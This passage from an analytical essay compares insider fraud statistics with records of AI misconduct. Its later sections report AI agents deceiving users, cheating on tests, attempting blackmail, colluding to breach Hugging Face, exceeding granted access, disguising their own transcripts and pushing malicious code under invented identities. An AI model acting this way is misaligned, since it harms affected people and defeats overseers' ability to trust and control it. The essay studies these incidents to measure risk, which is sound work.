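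The 29% estimate rests on very few cases. The published totals imply seven frauds among former Andersen clients and 14 among the other companies. The estimate rises to 59% when communications and transport companies are left out, apparently because four of the seven frauds among former Andersen clients were in that sector. The estimate for misstated accounts rests on 168 cases and stays between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region the researchers leave out. But a misstatement is weaker evidence of fraud than a securities case, and even the securities cases are allegations that companies settled out of court.

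### How far to trust the one-third estimate

If Andersen's clients had committed 50% more fraud than other companies, the true detection rate would be 50% instead of 33%. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of actual or suspected misconduct from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded and the ratio should have been close to 1. It was close to 1 for misstated accounts and enforcement releases. For securities fraud it was 0.63, but there were so few cases that this is compatible with both 1 and the original 0.47.

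The second assumption is almost certainly false, since no scrutiny finds every fraud. That makes the estimate conservative, because the true detection rate would be below 33% if former Andersen clients still concealed any fraud. The estimate could also err in the other direction if nervous new auditors corrected borderline accounts that other auditors would have left alone.

The cost estimate is less reliable. Dyck and colleagues assume that a detected fraud costs a company 25% of its equity value and an undetected one 10.9%. The first figure comes from *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), which studied 585 companies that faced enforcement action. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5m per company, and most of the loss came from damaged reputations, which reduced sales and made financing more expensive. The second figure is how much shares in companies with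 suspicious accounts underperformed over a year. The average of the two, weighted by the detection rate, is 15.6%. If 10% of companies lose that much, the total is 1.6% of all equity value a year, or $830bn in 2021.

However, the calculation applies a 25% fall in a company's share price to every year of the fraud, although the price falls only once, when the fraud comes out. The 241 securities frauds in the sample lasted nearly two years each, so counting the fall once would reduce the total to about 1.2%. Neither figure can be used to test the fraud examiners' guess that organisations lose 5% of revenue, because both figures measure shareholders' losses, while the guess mostly concerns theft from employers.

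### Rival estimates

Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, explain that records of caught companies reveal only the chance that a company cheats multiplied by the chance that a cheating company gets caught. The same records could therefore come from a few cheats with good detection or many cheats with poor detection. Assuming that 30% of cheats get caught on average, they estimated that no more than 15% of companies cheat.

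That result agreed with a 2013 draft of the Andersen study, but Hahn and colleagues warn that analyses with similar assumptions about detection will produce similar results. The Andersen study at least has evidence for its detection rate, though its estimate has changed over time. In a later draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) put the detection rate at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven.

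Other methods give very different answers. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2023) used past enforcement cases to predict which companies were misreporting. It estimated that 22.3% of listed companies misreport in an average year, and that regulators eventually punish 3.5% of those that start. By contrast, *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) estimated that about 14% of fraudulent companies in a sample of 550 had escaped detection, with a 90% interval from 3% to 28%.

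These two papers study different companies, and punishment by a regulator is a strict definition of detection. The 2026 paper also assumes that every fraudulent company is equally likely to appear in the records. If some companies are better at concealing fraud, that assumption is false and the model would underestimate the number of hidden frauds.

Figures on how long frauds take to discover can also mislead. In *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), half of the violations on one stock-market board took at least two years to come out, and the slowest took 16. Only 2.2% of cases took more than eight years, so the paper treats a company with eight clean years as honest. But that percentage excludes frauds that were never discovered, because they have no discovery date.

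### Two opposite distortions

Small offences are missing from the data because people ignore them or never write them down. A manager may warn a cashier who takes $20 and tell nobody else. The Basel records and the 2012 study of financial insiders leave out many such cases. These omissions make petty misconduct look less costly than it is.

Large offences can go undetected because offenders have more reason to hide them, and often more authority to do so. Hanssen spied on and off for two decades before his arrest. Missing such cases makes rare, serious offenders look less harmful than they are. But size can also expose an offence, as when Leeson could not hide a loss larger than his bank's capital. False accounts are in one respect easier to hide than embezzlement, because no money need be missing, so the Andersen estimate may be a poor guide to how often embezzlement is detected.

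Concealment also distorts the evidence on how skilled offenders are. If half of all offenders are skilled, and investigators catch 10% of the skilled ones and 50% of the rest, only one in six of the offenders they catch will be skilled. This may partly explain why most insiders in the case files used simple commands.

### A correction that can reverse the answer

If researchers knew the detection rate for each class of offence, they could correct the records:

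true loss = recorded loss ÷ detection rate

Suppose a group of firms records $1m of petty theft and $3m of grand fraud in a year. The table shows the corrected losses under four invented pairs of detection rates.

| Detection rate, petty theft | Detection rate, grand fraud | True petty loss | True grand loss | Grand fraud's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $1m | $3m | 75% |
| 50% | 33⅓% | $2m | $9m | 82% |
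| 10% | 33⅓% | $10m | $9m | 47% |
| 10% | 90% | $10m | $3.3m | 25% |

The records are the same in every row, but grand fraud's share of the true loss ranges from 25% to 82%. Petty theft costs more overall whenever

(detection rate of grand fraud ÷ detection rate of petty theft) > (recorded grand loss ÷ recorded petty loss)

The right-hand side is 3 here, so petty theft dominates if grand fraud is more than three times as likely to be detected. This comparison depends only on the ratio of the two detection rates, which a researcher may be able to judge without knowing either rate.

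In the Basel records, losses below €20,000 made up 19% of the money lost. If banks recorded these small losses less than about a quarter as completely as larger ones, the true total of small losses would be greater than that of large ones. This is possible, given how many banks left out small losses. However, these figures include accidents and crimes by outsiders as well as dishonesty by staff.

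The detection rate in the formula must be the share of losses detected, measured in money. The Andersen study estimates the share of cases detected, and the two are equal only if hidden frauds are as large on average as discovered ones. If losses are heavy-tailed, one enormous hidden fraud could make the correction far too small. The formula also fails when a firm has no recorded cases, because it then gives a corrected loss of zero at any detection rate, even if someone is embezzling from the firm.

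### Concentration in hindsight

Even if a few people cause most of the harm, an employer can remove them in advance only if it can identify them. Chicago's police complaint records offer a way to test whether this is possible, because they cover the whole force, including officers with no complaints.

Chalfin and Kaplan (2021), in *How many complaints against police officers can be abated*, used these records to estimate the effect of removing the worst officers. Over five years, 10% of officers accounted for 70% of the complaints about use of force. This concentration does not by itself show that dismissing those officers would prevent most such complaints.

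Part of that concentration arises because there are few complaints and many officers. If five complaints name five different people in a force of 1,000, then 0.5% of officers account for 100% of complaints, even if everyone was equally likely to receive one. In a 2020 draft, Chalfin and Kaplan call this "data density bias". To measure it, they assigned Chicago's 2,566 use-of-force complaints at random among 11,283 officers. The top 2% received 18% of the complaints, compared with 26% in the actual data.

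The same random assignment would give the top 10% of officers about 55% of the complaints. About 250 officers would have two or more, and around 19 would have at least three. Their files would seem to show a pattern of misconduct, although the simulation treats every officer as identical. The real records are more concentrated, so some officers do carry a higher risk. But a supervisor can't tell from two complaints whether an officer is one of them or has just been unlucky.

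Chalfin and Kaplan then tested what the police department could have known in advance. They ranked officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by the complaints they received in their first 18 months, then followed them for ten years. Replacing the worst 10% with officers from the middle of the ranking would have prevented only about 6% of use-of-force complaints. The early records did have some predictive value, since 19% of the officers who started in the worst 10% were also there later, nearly twice the rate expected by chance.

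Ranking officers on five years of complaints raises the reduction to about 16%, but those officers have had five years to do harm by then. Removing a tenth of the force would also be drastic, since Chicago dismissed only about 0.2% of its officers a year. The estimate leaves out any deterrent effect on the officers who remain. A 2021 press release, *Removing 'bad apples' from police forces unlikely to significantly reduce use-of-force complaints*, adds that even a small percentage reduction could mean hundreds fewer complaints a year in a city like Chicago.

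### Better predictions and costlier misconduct

*Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) applied machine learning to much more detailed Chicago data. The 5% of officers with the highest predicted risk accounted for about 22% of on-duty misconduct over the next two years. Replacing them with officers of average risk from the rest of the force would have prevented roughly 18% of it. This is a clear improvement, but most misconduct still came from officers outside that 5%. Even among the riskiest 1%, only 12% had a proven complaint of on-duty misconduct in those two years, so dismissing them all would mostly remove officers with no proven offence in that period.

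An accumulation of minor incidents predicted misconduct better than one serious incident did, and details about severity added little. This gives some support to the idea that small offences are a warning of larger ones, and unlike the case files, the data include officers who never went on to serious misconduct. But the outcome was any proven complaint, so the finding does not show that minor incidents predict the worst acts.

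Stoddard and colleagues also found that poor detection can lead a model to flag the wrong people. From 2017 the city upheld a larger share of complaints, probably because investigations had improved. Of the officers flagged only by a model trained on the newer records, 22% later committed misconduct, compared with 6% of those flagged only by a model trained on the older records.

Misconduct may be easier to target when researchers measure its cost. A summary from the American Economic Association describes a Chicago study in which the 1% of officers with the most civilian allegations generated almost five times as many lawsuit payouts and four times the total damages. Replacing these 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city more than $6m between 2009 and 2014, a useful sum but only about $50,000 per officer over the whole period.

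With fraud, an employer usually has even less to go on, because most known offenders have no prior recorded offences. Fraud losses are also heavy-tailed, so a few people can account for much of the total by chance. If 2,400 identical people each committed one fraud, with losses drawn from the lognormal fitted to the fraud examiners' cases, the costliest 1% would typically account for about half the total, and nobody could have predicted which 24 people would be responsible. An employer can, however, find out which jobs let someone approve large payments or alter the accounts. Owners and executives caused 44% of the losses in the fraud examiners' survey but make up a small fraction of most workforces, so a person's position is probably a better guide to potential losses than a clean record.

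## Records of misconduct by AI systems

Developers should be able to measure how often AI systems misbehave much better than employers can measure theft by staff. They can give a model the same task hundreds of times, keep a transcript of each attempt and count the attempts in which it broke a rule, whereas a bank can't rerun a year to see how many of its traders would cheat again. There are now some figures for how often AI systems misbehave, but very few for how serious the misconduct is.

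### Rates of deception and cheating

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses were deceptive in a sample representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, compared with 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. It counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by describing a check that the model had not run. Both models are now old, but at a rate of 2.1%, a company whose staff received 10,000 reasoning responses a day would get about 210 deceptive ones, most of which would probably do little harm, like a padded taxi receipt.

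Cheating seems to be more common on long, difficult tasks. The *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that required eight hours or more. Some agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) searched for hidden test cases instead of solving the problem.

The 16% is the share of successful runs that involved cheating, not the chance that a model will cheat on a given attempt. If 25 of 100 runs succeeded, four of those would have involved cheating, which is 4% of all attempts, plus any in which the model cheated and still failed. But for a manager who sees only work that appears finished, 16% is the more relevant figure, because about one piece in six would involve cheating.

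METR also analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. About 25 involved deception, and five involved actions that could have fooled users even on closer review. In one case from an Anthropic system card (a developer's published report on a model), an agent widened a confidence interval to make a solution obtained by cheating look plausible. Like the case files of human insiders, this set of incidents leaves out deception that nobody noticed, so it probably understates how many agents can hide what they did.

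### Controlled experiments

Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments placed models in jobs at fictional companies and gave them a reason to act against their employer, such as the threat of replacement. Some models resorted to blackmail. Pistillo and colleagues cite this work alongside tests in which models sabotaged tasks or tried to copy themselves. They caution that models that do these things in adversarial tests will not necessarily do them in deployment.

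The difficulty is that the rate of misconduct has two factors:

misconduct per task = (chance that the opportunity arises) × (chance that the model takes it)

An experiment that gives a model an opportunity for misconduct in every test estimates only how often the model takes such opportunities, not how often they arise in real use. If a model blackmailed its employer in half of all tests, but a similar situation arose in one real task in ten million, the model would commit blackmail once in 20 million tasks. The experiment would still be useful to an employer who planned to put the model in exactly that situation.

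In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do safety-related work, which could also slow the research but isn't deceptive when done openly.

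Sabotage can be too rare to show up in a test. If *n* independent trials contain no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. A thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a rate of about 0.3%, or about 3,000 acts of sabotage in a million tasks.

Hägele and colleagues compared consistent and scattered errors in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, using tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. Because harder questions usually take longer to answer, they also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were much less consistent with one another but about as accurate.

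Averaging several attempts reduced the variance of the errors in proportion to the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged. However, averaging can't undo an action such as deleting a database, and the researchers note that real-world actions are often irreversible.

Their prediction of scattered failures has an exception that matters for the incidents of 2026. Training can reward something other than what the developer intended, such as passing a test instead of doing the work. The researchers believe their tasks had little of this problem, but they worry that where it exists, consistent errors would dominate as models become more capable.

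### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test models' hacking skills. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the runs, that targeted real people and organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
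| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One of the ten affected runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Mythos 5. The rate is 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35%.

The 19 actions were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials. AISI attributes most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. Each of the nine Mythos 5 runs contained at least one action, so no single run can account for more than nine, and this activity probably continued across several runs. An analyst could reasonably count 19 acts, ten offending runs or only a few connected incidents.

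In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The planning and concealment make this more than an error or an opportunistic act. But the agent was trying to solve the puzzle AISI had given it, and AISI found no sign of a separate goal. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that agents can do damage without an agenda of their own.

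AISI's own mistakes contributed to the misconduct, since some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it had to go outside the intended scope to solve the puzzle. In other runs, agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions affected real people, which makes the agent's intent hard to judge.

The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking. But they had no privileged access to their targets, so the maintainer could refuse the code, and did. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it thinks several attempts came close to succeeding. The agent showed considerable sophistication but was poorly placed to do harm, the opposite of the payments clerk who can send $500,000 with one click.

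Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that Anthropic disclosed, before AISI's report, that Claude had hacked three companies, but it gives no losses for them. AISI concludes from its own incident and those at Anthropic and OpenAI that harm may come from capable agents exceeding their authority in internal research, as well as from people misusing public models.

### The Hugging Face breach

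In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research scientist investigated what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

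The participation rate depends on which agents are in the denominator:

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All those launched, assuming at least 20,000 | At most 3.5% |
| Those that used the message board | About 58% |
| The 533 active on the board as the attack grew | Over 90% |

Nearly every agent that found the board during the attack soon joined in, while agents that never found it had little chance to do so. Testing agents in isolation would not have shown this effect, just as a theft experiment that tests participants one at a time would not show collusion.

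The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) OpenAI's models had never solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents with apparently impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already found the right answer by cheating but believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

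The breach began with a mistake about the scoring, but the attack was deliberate in most of the ways that matter for human insiders. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical. Some agents coordinated the work of others. One sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

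The breach is hard to classify as either coherent or incoherent scheming. Hundreds of agents pursued a common aim for days, which random errors would not produce. But the aim was a passing score, and OpenAI reports that agents sometimes disrupted each other's work. Neither account establishes that the agents had a lasting goal beyond the test. Consistent pursuit of the wrong reward, the exception that Hägele and colleagues allowed for, describes the breach better than either label.

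#### Ten weeks of escalation

The sequence began with a trivial act on 12 May, when an agent left a note on a shared server during training, asking others for a missing file. An agent got forbidden internet access on 26 May, and agents had administrator control of the server by 26 June. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

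OpenAI also looked back at a training run that contributed to the main model involved. As the run went on, agents more often probed their surroundings outside the permitted limits and communicated with each other without authorisation. Training then reinforced some of the probing, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques later. This resembles Cheynel and colleagues' account of managers who commit larger frauds after getting away with smaller ones, although here the training process changed the model and agents shared discoveries through the message board.

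It is the best-documented case so far of small violations by AI systems leading to a serious one. But the record starts from a known disaster, as it does with human embezzlers. To measure how well small violations predict large ones, OpenAI would also need to count the training runs in which agents left forbidden notes or probed a server but did nothing worse.

OpenAI had chances to intervene, as Barings and Société Générale did. An OpenAI team saw the message-board activity and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI uncovered the agents' activity only after another alert on 19 July, three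 days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

#### What the breach cost

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into an account at another service that Axios does not name. Dubach, who analysed the breach on his website, reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days and found no unauthorised software changes that had shipped. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

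The agents were supposed to have almost no outside access, but they acquired more, which made the harm possible. A list of the permissions OpenAI had granted them would therefore have badly understated what they could reach. Human insiders also gain access over time, but usually over years rather than days.

None of these accounts gives the cost of the breach. Much of it probably came from the response, as in Ponemon's surveys. OpenAI quarantined the internal model and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Those delays could easily have cost more than the direct damage, but much of that cost would come from OpenAI's caution about what the models might do next.

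#### How reliable are the records?

The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Evidence about the earlier training incidents and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

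Even the transcripts were not entirely reliable. In about 7% of those the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their recorded actions as different ones. All the examples were small. The agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer rather than human investigators, but the false entries could mislead both. Complete transcripts are the main advantage AI developers have over employers, and developers lose some of that advantage if a model can alter its own record.

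METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether agents actively deceived people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

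### Incidents that users post online

The AISI and Hugging Face incidents happened in evaluations with unusual permissions. Among these sources, the largest collection of evidence from ordinary use is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), an AISI-funded study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It draws on a search of the social network X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that contained screenshots or shared transcripts of AI systems behaving badly.

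They found the cases in four steps:

| Stage | Posts or incidents |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched search terms about AI and either scheming or a shocked reaction | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Incidents left after removing duplicates and experiments | 698 |

The scores combine the strength of the evidence with how strategic and serious the behaviour was, so they do not measure harm alone. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest accepted score. A further 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

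The researchers checked Claude's scoring on 52 posts. Its scores agreed with the reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to measure a very low rate of false alarms, and even a very low rate matters because Claude accepted only one in 205 of the posts it scored. If it wrongly accepted 0.2% of the unsuitable posts, about 365 of the 895 accepted posts (41%) would be false alarms.

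The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so a general increase in discussion does not explain most of the growth. Several new agents came out during the period, and people may simply have given them more work. As Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge, the collection does not count the tasks AI systems completed without incident, so it cannot provide a rate of misconduct per task.

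They also expect heavy under-reporting. Many users don't post on X or wouldn't recognise a suspicious response, and companies often forbid staff to share transcripts. A successful deception would produce no post. But some screenshots may be fake, and some users may have mistaken an ordinary error for a lie.

#### The costliest cases look like mistakes

Most of the deceptions were about work the system had not done. One coding agent twice confirmed that it had saved files when it hadn't, and the user lost the data. Another system invented the results of financial tests. Over several months, Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. A model can give the same false answer in each new conversation without any lasting intention to deceive, so the duration alone doesn't show that Grok had a plan.

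In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The behaviour took several steps and had an identifiable aim, but the agent could not force its code into the library.

Much larger losses came from cases with weaker evidence of scheming:

| System | What happened | Reported harm |
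|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | It deleted a live system's servers and database | The database held two and a half years of student submissions |
| Google's Antigravity | It misread an instruction to clear a cache | A user's entire drive, including years of photographs, was gone |
| An agent in charge of cryptocurrency | It gave in to a stranger's manipulative request | It transferred about $270,000 of tokens, and their price fell by 60% |
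| Amazon's Kiro | It deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud infrastructure | A 13-hour outage |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that these harms may have resulted from limited ability, such as misunderstanding an instruction, rather than deliberate deception. Their collection also includes a lawsuit alleging a link between conversations with an OpenAI chatbot and a murder-suicide. If the allegation is true, this is by far the most serious harm they recorded, but they doubt that it is a straightforward case of scheming.

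In this small group of cases, harm was more closely related to an agent's access than to evidence of deception. The agents that did the most financial or technical damage could already delete databases or transfer money. Most of their actions resemble an administrator wiping a database by typing in the wrong window, so they fit better under negligence than under either hypothesis about deliberate misconduct, whether rare and serious or common and petty.

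### Missing losses

None of these sources gives losses by type of AI misconduct. The collection from X contains a few monetary amounts, and the evaluation reports describe damaged systems without estimating the cost of the damage. The data are therefore too sparse to calculate how concentrated losses from AI misconduct are, or even to compare the total cost of many small deceptions with that of one serious breach.

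Other collections have different gaps. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on news stories, which are more likely to cover unusual or dramatic harm. The OECD monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) describes the nearly 700 cases from X in a single item, so the numbers of entries in the two collections are not comparable.

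The absence of a known catastrophic loss from scheming is also weak evidence about severity. AI agents have had wide access for only a short time, and a short record usually misses rare losses. Their access is increasing, so early losses may be a poor guide to later ones.

New laws should improve the record of serious incidents. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents. These reports could cover models that a company uses only internally, which users on X never see. But the severity thresholds would exclude most small deceptions, much as the €20,000 threshold excludes petty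 theft from the main Basel comparison. To estimate the losses from those deceptions, developers would have to check a random sample of ordinary tasks and record the loss from each one, including the many with no loss.

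## What carries over from human insiders to deceptive AI

Records of AI misconduct contain few losses, which makes data on human insiders a tempting substitute. Findings that depend on the jobs people hold should apply to an AI system in the same job, but those that depend on human motives, careers or fear of prison may not.

### The case for the comparison

Martin and Mercer make the broadest case for the analogy. They want personnel security staff, who vet and monitor employees, to work with AI researchers, and they argue that one taxonomy can describe insiders of both kinds. It has five main variables:

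| Variable | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the person knew that the act was illicit | Whether the aim comes from the design or the prompt, or emerged without either |
| Outside influence | Whether someone such as a foreign state directs or coerces the person | Whether an outsider manipulates the system, for example by planting instructions |
| Covertness | How well the person hides | Possibly greater, because AI is fast and unfamiliar and may have trained on every known insider case |
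| Timing | Most known insiders turn after joining | The propensity may predate deployment, or come later from new data or altered prompts |
| Access | Tends to grow over the years | Often wide from the start, because organisations use AI to process large volumes of data |

Martin and Mercer accept that people and AI systems work in very different ways and that the evidence on insider risk is weak for both. Intent is the hardest problem for them. They argue that a misleading answer from a language model does not mean the model is scheming, because it lacks consciousness in the human sense. That argument is hard to reconcile with a taxonomy that puts intent first. An analyst could avoid the problem by defining intent through behaviour, for example by testing whether a model hides an act only when someone might check it.

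One of their contrasts is already out of date. In 2025 they wrote that AI systems generally do not interact with one another, but a year later about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

Pistillo and colleagues address the US government, which now runs AI models on classified networks and has more than 1.3 million users on its military platform, GenAI.mil. They say insider risk has two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider means harm. They call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human insiders because the models can meet both conditions. They say the risk from AI could be greater, since most official definitions of an insider refer to a person and existing programmes may not cover AI.

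The two elements in this argument, authorised access and the ability to do damage, do not distinguish a scheming AI from faulty software, because a payroll program with a bug has both. They also do not show how often either one causes harm. Most of the evidence of misaligned behaviour also comes from tests, a limitation that Pistillo and colleagues accept.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They then compared the draft with insider-risk guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, the successor to CPNI. Both documents included sabotage as an important risk, but the safety case largely or entirely omitted leaks of commercial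 secrets, the AI's influence over employees, and the chance that it might help an outsider get into the company's systems.

The guidance treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary conditions for malicious behaviour. The safety case covers capability and opportunity but has little on motivation, because it assumes the agent is misaligned. That assumption is sensibly cautious for an engineer, but it means the safety case doesn't estimate how likely misalignment is, and nobody can compare rare and common misconduct without that estimate.

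Barrett and colleagues call a scheming AI only "somewhat analogous" to a human insider. Their draft borrowed an argument from Google DeepMind that relies on human stealth being equivalent to AI stealth. They described this equivalence as an unvalidated assumption.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and calls the analogy "precise". It argues that the most dangerous human insiders have absorbed a subtly wrong version of their organisation's goals, so they seem loyal until an unfamiliar situation exposes the difference. Few of the worst human cases fit that description. Leeson, Kerviel and Hanssen knew they were breaking the rules and hid it. The survey also concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an AI, but this follows from its definition, which covers only systems that behave correctly when tested.

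### Placement becomes permissions

The link between placement and loss should carry over best, because it depends more on the job than on whoever does it. If a payment system accepts transfers of up to $500,000, one false instruction can cost $500,000 whether a clerk or an AI agent sends it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for bad loans, which multiplies the chance of default by the amount owed and the share of it that the bank would lose. Their version is

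expected harm = (probability of a harmful action) × (severity) × (reach)

Reach, or "blast radius", is how much the agent's action can affect. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, stress that their numbers are illustrative. The formula helps organise the problem, but nobody has yet estimated its terms for real deployments.

Companies could test how authority affects the damage an insider does more cleanly with AI than with people. An executive differs from a clerk in age, pay and experience as well as authority, so the fraud examiners' figures by rank cannot isolate the effect of authority. A company can give the same model different permissions in otherwise identical simulated jobs and compare the damage.

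Permissions still don't fully measure an AI system's placement. The Hugging Face agents obtained access that nobody had granted them. An agent with very few permissions might also persuade an employee to use their own permissions for it or, as Martin and Mercer suggest, convince a manager that it needs more access to do its work.

An organisation chart can also show duties as separate when they aren't. Barings collapsed after it let Leeson both make trades and record them. A bank that gives trading to one AI agent and settlement to another appears to have separated the two jobs, but if both agents are copies of one model, it may in effect have given both to one actor, as Barings did.

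### Skill in every post

Most known human offenders used little technical skill, partly because the same person seldom has both the skill and a position in which to use it. Suppose that 5% of a firm's 1,000 employees have the skill to hide a large theft and 5% have the authority needed to commit one. If the two are unrelated, only two or three people have both (5% × 5% × 1,000 = 2.5). If a skilled AI model fills every post, it has both in all 50 posts that carry that authority.

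The currency trader in the 2004 banking study, who had both, shows how much that combination can cost.

However, skill helps an insider little where nobody checks. Hanssen was careless with his Soviet money, yet he was not caught for two decades. Extra skill would matter most in organisations whose controls can stop ordinary offenders, and many organisations lack such controls.

The contrast with people may also be smaller than it appears in the case files, because investigators probably miss more of the skilled offenders than the unskilled ones. And current AI agents mix sophistication with blunders. They planned deception in AISI's tests, and users have reported accidental deletions.

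### One disposition, many copies

Human offenders are few, and they differ from one another and from their colleagues. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* points out that few companies need to worry that even 10% of their staff are spies, but a model that schemes in one context may well scheme in others.

Two hypothetical firms have 1,000 jobs each. In the first, every employee has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being a serious offender. In the second, copies of one AI model fill every job, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model has a serious offender's disposition.

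| | 1,000 different people | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of offenders | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no offenders | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are offenders | Effectively zero | 0.1% |

The expected number of offenders is the same, but the firms face very different risks. The first firm will probably have one or two among hundreds of honest colleagues who may notice something. The second will almost certainly have none, but if one of its agents is an offender, all 1,000 are, and an agent reviewing another's work will have the same disposition.

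The same reasoning applies to petty misconduct, with less extreme numbers. If each of N agents misbehaves with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number that misbehave is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

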